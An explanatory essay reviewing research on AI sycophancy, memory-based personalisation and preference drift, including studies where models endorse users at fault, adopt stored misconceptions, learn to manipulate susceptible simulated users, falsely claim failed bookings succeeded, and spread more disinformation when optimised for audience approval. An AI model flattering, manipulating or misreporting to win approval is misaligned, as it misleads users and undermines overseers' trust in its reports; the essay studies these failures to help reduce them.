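In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues showed why approval is a poor guide. They first measured how often 11 models endorse what users have done. On Reddit posts where voters had found the writer at fault, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of actions in a set of harmful, deceptive or illegal ones. Cheng describes one case in KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026), in which a user had kept someone waiting on a video call for half an hour to watch them suffer. Some models called this hurtful, while others suggested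 that the user was setting a boundary.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read either a sycophantic answer or one that matched the human verdict. In the other, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model over eight turns.

| Effect of the sycophantic answers | Imagined disputes | Real conflict |
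|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% and −21% | −10% |

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who measured success by ratings, trust or return visits would have wrongly chosen the sycophantic model.

The percentages describe changes in average ratings, and the effects in the real conversations were fairly small. Willingness to make amends fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The researchers measured what people intended to do after a single conversation, so we don't know how many people didn't apologize as a result. But the experiments randomly assigned people to the two kinds of answer, which makes them much stronger evidence of cause and effect than correlations from chat logs.

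Neither using a neutral, machine-like tone nor telling participants that the answer came from an AI reduced the effects of the sycophantic answers. An exploratory analysis in the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues suggests a possible reason. The sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's perspective, and a change of tone wouldn't correct that omission.

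### Whether goals and reactions would help

Training on users' goals is meant to avoid the problems of training on what pleases them, and in the student's case it might. Someone who wants to pass an exam needs to know what a p-value is, so a rewrite based on that goal would correct the mistake even if the student would have enjoyed the congratulations more.

A rewrite based on dissatisfaction could do the reverse. Suppose the assistant corrects the student's definition of a p-value, and the student replies that their lecturer taught the original definition and asks the assistant to mark it as right. A model told to fix whatever upset the user may then accept the wrong definition. The correct answer becomes the rejected response in a preference pair, and DPO makes answers like it less likely. RLHI's safety instruction wouldn't prevent this, because a wrong definition of a p-value isn't a safety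 issue. The method's quality filter may reject some of these rewrites if the reward model detects the statistical error and doesn't score the wrong answer higher for fitting the persona.

A private reaction could make this better or worse. If the student notes that the correction made them feel stupid, the rewriter can keep the correction and change the wording. The message "just mark it as right" gives no sign that the wording was the problem. If the student notes that the assistant was wrong, the rewriter is under the same pressure as before. In ThoughtTrace, GPT-5.4 had to address whatever complaint the user had made, and ThoughtTrace doesn't report any check of whether the complaints were justified.

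A different weakness of stated goals is that they can rest on false beliefs. The student might ask for help memorising the wrong definition in time for the exam. Someone in a family dispute might say they want their sister to admit she was wrong. An assistant rewarded for progress towards that goal has to take the user's side before hearing the sister's account.

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested how assistants respond after storing users' mistaken beliefs, rather than their goals. They simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception about science, medicine or morality, then asked the model a related question with a right and a wrong answer. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the user's wrong answer.

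| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

The memory systems did worse than the full conversation mainly because of what they left out. Mem0 tends to save what the user said and discard the assistant's objections, so the false belief comes back later as a fact about the user. Having the assistant push back harder in the original conversation made almost no difference with Mem0. But when the user accepted the correction, the rate on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%.

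Memories influenced models just as much when users were right. On moral questions that models had first got wrong, memories of the user's correct belief led them to the right answer in 72–87% of cases. The models gave weight to the user's view without doing much to check it. A stored goal could easily include a false belief and influence models in the same way.

No published study appears to have measured sycophancy after training on stated goals. The experiments on reactions and simulated goals measured general quality, preference-following or task success, and a more sycophantic model could score higher on at least the first two. A first test would need few resources: researchers could train copies of a model on ThoughtTrace's reactions and follow-ups, as Jin and colleagues did, and run each copy on the SycoDrift messages. They would need to add some messages in which the user is clearly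 right, because SycoDrift has none, so a model that disagreed with every user would get an excellent score.

### Reducing sycophancy

Bensal and colleagues report the most encouraging results. They tried three changes to Mem0 and separately tested how well the system remembered facts with each one.

| Change | Sycophancy on moral questions | Accuracy on the memory test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 73.6% |
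| Warn the model that memories may be opinions or misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Extract memories from the assistant's messages too | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Replace the memories with a summary of both sides | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The last two reduced sycophancy by more than half without harming recall, but neither is ready to use as it stands. Including the assistant's messages led Mem0 to record the assistant's corrections as the user's beliefs, and the summaries can't handle information that changes. Even in the best result, the sycophancy rate was about twice the rate with the full conversation.

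Grading for validity could help earlier, when developers choose training data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking preference data by type of claim and reweighting it so that it doesn't reward agreement where correction was needed. For rewrites, developers would discard any pair in which the "better" answer gives in to an invalid claim and keep those in which it rightly concedes a point. The grader seems accurate enough for a first pass, but nobody has trained a model on data filtered this way. Personal disputes would also be hard to grade, because the only account of the facts comes from the user.

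The other obvious step is to leave the profile out when it isn't relevant. PRISK tested this by having five models consider whether they needed the personal information before answering. This nearly eliminated irrelevant personalisation in some models. Claude Haiku 4.5's score, where higher is better, rose from 15.6 to 91.0. The step helped much less with omitted options and sycophancy. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for including useful options rose only from 30.6 to 38.9, compared with 83.0 without personal information. Gemini 2.5 Pro's sycophancy score rose from 0.4 to 21.0, compared with 55.1 without personal information.

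Hu and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they filtered or compressed memories after retrieval. The methods that reduced overuse of memory the most (by up to 20%) often made the assistant worse at using memories it needed (by up to 8.5%). The methods that left this ability intact reduced overuse by at most 6.7%.

A profile's relevance is probably the wrong test for whether it will cause sycophancy. In SycoDrift, the profile that fitted the user's claim did the most harm, and an unrelated profile did little. The student's anxiety is relevant to how the assistant should answer, but it also makes the assistant more likely to say that the definition is fine. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving profiles out when a task calls for correction or disagreement, but the assistant can't determine whether a task does until it has assessed the claim.

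The assistant could avoid this by assessing the claim without the profile, then using the profile only to decide how to word the answer. Jain and colleagues propose a similar method, in which a model compares its answer with one written without any context to see whether it has become more agreeable. They haven't tested this, and it works only if the answer without context is sound. In their study, GPT 4.1 Mini found no fault with the user in 73% of the answers it gave without context.

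## How preferences drift, in the user and in the model

An assistant's picture of its user can be accurate in March and wrong by June. The statistics student may have passed the exam and no longer want hints. Or, after months of instant solutions, the student may have lost interest in working things out alone. It's also possible that the student is much the same but the model has changed, because it was trained on thank-you messages during those months. These are all forms of preference drift, but they have different causes and require different evidence.

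### When the user changes and the stored picture doesn't

*Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that people's higher-level goals can shift over months, while most training methods and metrics for language models assume fixed preferences. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice such shifts. In their opening example, a user who likes philosophical discussion in the Socratic style becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct frameworks, but never tells the assistant. If she then asks whether being liked matters more than being respected, an assistant that replies with Socratic questions is accurately recalling a preference she no longer has.

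The researchers first measured how often life events change what people want. They surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Participants described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, rated six preferences it might affect, and rated them again at the next survey. For 17.5% of the 470 events that went ahead and had complete ratings, between two and five of the six ratings changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that change may be noise, since people seldom rate the same thing identically twice.

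They used these figures to generate six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users, about 163,000 tokens per user. Each life event had a 15% chance of changing several related preferences. The user mentioned the event without stating the new preferences, although later conversations could reflect them. Each of the 4,245 test questions offers five answers, one of which fits the user's current preference. If the preference has changed, another answer usually fits the old one. The researchers kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history, so a model can score below the 20% expected from guessing.

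The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% right, and ten scored below 20%. All 25 did worse on preferences that had changed, but only by 2.7 points on average. They chose the outdated preference in 29.2% of their errors, compared with 25% if errors were spread evenly. Most errors therefore had little to do with change, because the models often failed to identify even stable preferences in such long histories. In a version with shorter histories, where the user had expressed the preference within the past two weeks, the outdated option accounted for 47.7% of errors.

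In a smaller experiment that isolates the problem better, Li and colleagues took 200 questions and gave GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon only the conversations covering the old preference, the life event and any later signs of the new preference. The models scored 27.0% and 58.0%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 points. The models could evidently use the new preference when the user stated it, but often failed to infer it.

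Memory systems didn't help. Keyword search lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences from 52.1% to 42.2%. It found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, less often than a random draw would have (22.1%), because a conversation about a promotion shares few words with a question about being liked. Mem0 did about as well as the full history. Taking notes made the models less accurate, even when they were told to record changed preferences.

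A life event is a good time for an assistant to ask about the user's preferences, but the assistant shouldn't assume they have changed. More than 80% of the events in the human study produced no change of the size the researchers were looking for, so a user who becomes chief executive may well still enjoy Socratic discussion.

### When the assistant changes the user

Asking is less useful if the assistant has already influenced the answer. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out this problem formally. Reinforcement learning normally scores everything a system does with one fixed reward function. They instead let the scores depend on the person's cognitive state (preferences, beliefs and emotions), which the system's actions can change:

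$$(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}) \sim \mathcal{T}(\cdot \mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t), \qquad U = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

- $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, and $a_t$ is what the assistant does.
- $\theta_t$ is the person's cognitive state at that step.
- $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probabilities of the next situation and the next cognitive state.
- $R_\theta$ is the score that a person in state $\theta$ would give to the step.
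- $H$ is the number of steps, and $U$ is the total that training tries to maximise.

The second formula does not specify $\theta$, so a developer has to decide whether to use the scores of the user as they were at the start, at each step, or at the end.

In one example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further showing at +100. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. The best strategy for any period longer than two steps is therefore to convert him and keep showing him conspiracy theories.

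Using Bob's initial preferences throughout would prevent this, unless he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records them, in which case the assistant would work to keep him one. Recording his preferences again might not help, because Bob may confirm that he wants to stay as he is.

The mathematics alone can't identify this as bad influence. If the assistant were encouraging exercise, which Bob disliked at first and later enjoyed, the same numbers would describe something he might be grateful for. Carroll and colleagues compare eight choices of whose scores to use and find a weakness in each:

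| Whose scores count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | Rewards turning the user into someone easier to please |
| The user at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to being changed |
| The user at the start | Can lock the user into their initial preferences |
| The user as they would have become without the assistant | Gives up on helping the user develop beyond that |
| The user at each moment, with no influence allowed | May leave the assistant unable to do much |
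| The user now, looking one step ahead | Still rewards influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
| One version of the user, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version, all of which must prefer the result to inaction | May permit only inaction when the versions disagree |

Training on reactions is somewhat like using the user's scores at the end, which is how Carroll and colleagues interpret standard RLHF. In both cases, the person judging the answer has already read it, so an answer can earn a good reaction by changing the person's mind.

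In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed that a model can learn to exploit this. They trained a small Llama model on positive and negative ratings from simulated users, and it learned to encourage harmful habits and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. When only 2% of users were susceptible, it learned to manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. Further safety training and filtering by a judge model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. However, the simulation made the susceptible users easy to spot, because their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent.

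Later work found similar effects when models compete for an audience. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models on the sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. Misrepresentation, disinformation and other harmful behaviours became more common in nine out of ten cases. Also training the models to predict the audience's thoughts didn't prevent this. The largest reported increase, 188.6%, was in disinformation, which rose from 1.66% to 4.79% of one model's posts. The other model's disinformation rate on the same task fell. In 925 comparisons, real people chose the trained model's product descriptions 56.2% of the time, so at least some of what it learned from simulated buyers also worked on humans.

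Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations in *Who's in Charge?*, which provides the best evidence from ordinary use. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements with the model's, or lead the user to hand over decisions that depend on their values. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three received more approval than average. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers didn't reliably discourage these risks either.

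Some users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given before they sent the message would have counted in the draft's favour. However, Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because chat logs rarely show what someone believed or valued beforehand.

### Five days of relationship advice

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested whether personalisation itself changes people. They analysed 992 participants who each had five conversations about relationships, one a day, for a total of 4,960. Each conversation lasted 15–20 minutes and had an assigned topic, such as setting boundaries or showing appreciation. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of the assistant:

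- one with no personal information
- one with summaries of the participant's previous conversations in the study
- one with a persona that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from a long intake survey

Many of the changes over the five days happened with all three versions. In the group without personalisation, closeness to the AI rose by 0.19 standard deviations a day, perceived competence by 0.15, usefulness by 0.12 and self-reported conversation depth by 0.12. Personalisation did not significantly change how fast any of these rose.

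Akbulut and colleagues attribute the changes to repeated exposure, which is plausible. But every participant used an AI, and no comparison group answered the same daily questionnaires without having conversations. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of using the assistant from the effect of repeatedly answering questions about it.

The random assignment provides stronger evidence about differences between the versions. The table gives each personalised group's difference from the group without personalisation, in standard deviations. A dagger marks results with p below 0.05, all from exploratory analyses that the researchers didn't correct for multiple testing.

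| Outcome | Past conversations | Intake survey |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the AI, averaged over the study | +0.03 | +0.08 |
| Willingness to follow its advice, first day | −0.35† | −0.41† |
| Finding it acceptable to seek advice from chatbots | −0.23† | −0.16† |
| Finding it acceptable to seek care from chatbots | −0.16† | −0.03 |
| Accepting impossible suggestions from the AI | +0.05 | +0.07 |
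| Accepting plausible suggestions from the AI | +0.17† | +0.10 |
| Regret about sharing information or decisions | +0.08 | +0.13 |

(For outcomes measured every day, the standard deviation excludes stable differences between people, which makes the effects look larger than they would on the usual scale.)

Users' lower willingness to follow advice can't be entirely a response to the assistant knowing them too well. The difference was already there on the first day, when the assistant in the past-conversations group had no past conversations to use. It had only instructions on how to personalise, which may have produced the difference. By the fifth day, the estimated gap had roughly halved in the survey group, where willingness rose faster than without personalisation, but it had shrunk less in the past-conversations group.

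Participants also disclosed more than they seemed to notice. When the assistant was personalised using past conversations, the number of personal details in their messages rose faster than without personalisation, by an extra 0.08 standard deviations a day. The average count was 3.34, compared with 3.04 without personalisation, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction. Yet the participants with personalisation didn't rate their conversations as any more intimate.

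Akbulut and colleagues also report that participants in two of the groups became less comfortable asking other people for advice, but those in the survey group did not. After the study, the survey group was 0.29 standard deviations more comfortable consulting a subject-matter expert than the group without personalisation. Among the preregistered tests, this was the only difference between versions to remain significant after correction. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that an assistant drawing on survey data seems more like a machine and so less like a substitute for a friend.

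Five days is too short to tell whether these changes last or whether anyone's relationships suffered. The researchers measured how comfortable participants were with asking a friend for advice, not whether they did. They also told the models to use only what participants had stated, so the trial doesn't cover inferred preferences. People using an assistant by choice would pick their own topics, and some would stop using it. None of the assistants trained on participants' reactions, so we can't learn from the trial what happens when the user and the model change each other.

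In a longer trial, run with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT daily for 28 days (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*). Their preferences for whom to talk to about personal matters shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or another participant. Afterwards, 70.1% of the AI group said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to another participant. The effect held even for people who had originally asked for a human. An assistant that recorded this preference for AI would have partly caused it.

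### When the model changes as it learns

A model that keeps training on its users' reactions can drift even if the users stay the same. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small Qwen3 models work during the day and trained them each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. There were 127 runs, some lasting a simulated year. In most runs, the model did 30 new shopping tasks a day for simulated users in WebShop, an artificial online store.

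The main comparison varied the criterion for choosing which attempts to train on. Scores range from 0 to 100 on shopping tasks kept out of training, and each is an average of four or five runs.

| Basis for accepting an attempt | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63.2 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model's own judgement | 27.0 |
| The model's own judgement, with the user's words | 23.1 |
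| No learning | 14.2 |

The models that judged themselves improved quickly at first. By day 7, those that did not see the user's words had reached 55 and those that did had reached 45, but both then lost most of the gain. In a separate year-long test, self-judging models that saw the user's words peaked at 52 around day 6 and finished at 5. A single model trained on true outcomes finished the year at 61.

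Kongsilp then tried scoring the assistant with a separate model that read only the request and the user's reaction. This model was frozen during each run, so the assistant's training couldn't change how the assistant was judged. But when the simulated users behaved more like people, the scoring model counted politely giving up as success. One shopper wanted loafers, got nothing, thanked the assistant for trying and left, and the model gave this reaction the top score. Three of the five runs collapsed after the assistant learned from one to three such reactions on the first night.

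The next version of the reader first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and ignored it if not. On recorded reactions, this cut the share of polite give-ups and complaints it counted as success from 15.8% to 1.0%. Four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the scores of models trained on true outcomes. But by day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22, although no more than 10% of their lessons came from failed attempts. They were learning from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 for the models trained on true outcomes. Having so few lessons may explain the decline, but Kongsilp didn't test a model that learned from two true successes a day.

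Reading users' reactions more accurately can't help when the users themselves are mistaken. In a customer-service test, the customer couldn't see the database that recorded whether a booking had changed. About 80% of the conversations that the improved reader accepted were failures for which the customer had sincerely thanked the agent. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. Training on true outcomes also lowered it, from 23% to 13%. About three-quarters of those correct examples came from airline tasks, and the model improved at these while getting worse at retail and phone support.

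Across 97 shopping runs of 14 days each, final scores tended to be lower when failed attempts made up more of the lessons (rank correlation −0.81). This is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces mostly failures. The first night is a cleaner test because every model starts at about the same level. Six of the seven runs with a reaction reader that learned from a failed attempt that night ended at 3 or below. Only one of the other thirteen runs with a reaction reader finished below 28, and it never learned anything.

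These models are very small, and most of what they learned in the shop was to complete a purchase. Before training, they bought something on 19% of tasks. Training on true outcomes raised this to 99%, but the quality of what they bought hardly changed. The models trained on true outcomes also lacked the retries and preference pairs that the others received, which could explain part of the gap. Larger models may judge themselves better and decay more slowly. But the experiment shows a risk that a few rounds of training would not reveal, because the self-judging models looked successful for the first week.

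### What a written goal changes

A written goal gives developers and users something to check the assistant against. In the shop, the request was for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the benchmark could score any purchase against it whether or not the shopper was polite. The statistics student's goal is harder to use this way, because the exam result arrives weeks after the answers that contributed to it. But the student or a developer can read the goal and ask whether the assistant is still working towards it, which they can't do with a preference spread across a model's weights.

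The goal can still become outdated. HorizonBench provides the closest thing to evidence for confirming it periodically, since adding one sentence that stated a changed preference raised accuracy by 11 to 22 points. Even then, GPT-6 Astra got about half of the questions wrong. The researchers also knew that the sentence they added was true. They didn't test how often an assistant should ask, whether people would answer accurately, or how soon they would tire of being asked.

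The timing of the question may matter too. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults write advice for people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city. Before writing, some discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or promote any values. The rest read a fixed AI-written list of considerations. Those who had chatted then gave more weight to personal interests, such as achievement, relative to social ones. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations and had almost disappeared by the next task.

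Rahman and colleagues measured general values, not goals for an assistant, but their result is a reason to be careful about asking "what do you want to achieve?" at the end of a conversation. The answer may partly reflect the conversation, and an assistant that stores it could preserve a shift that would otherwise have faded within the hour. Asking before the conversation, or on another day, would avoid some of this, but it wouldn't stop people from making their goals sound better when they know someone will read them.

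Users could also correct a stored goal themselves. Akbulut and colleagues recommend letting people easily find and remove personal information they have shared, but their trial didn't test this. ChatGPT's editable memory summary already allows something similar. No published trial seems to have tested whether people keep such records up to date, or whether doing so reduces drift. Editing the record doesn't change the model's weights, so a model already trained on the old goal may continue to favour it.

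Letting Bob confirm or edit his goal doesn't solve his problem, because if the assistant has changed what he wants, he will agree with the new goal and leave it as it is. A dated list of his earlier goals would at least let him see what he wanted before he started using the assistant, though he would still have to decide whether his earlier or current goals were right.
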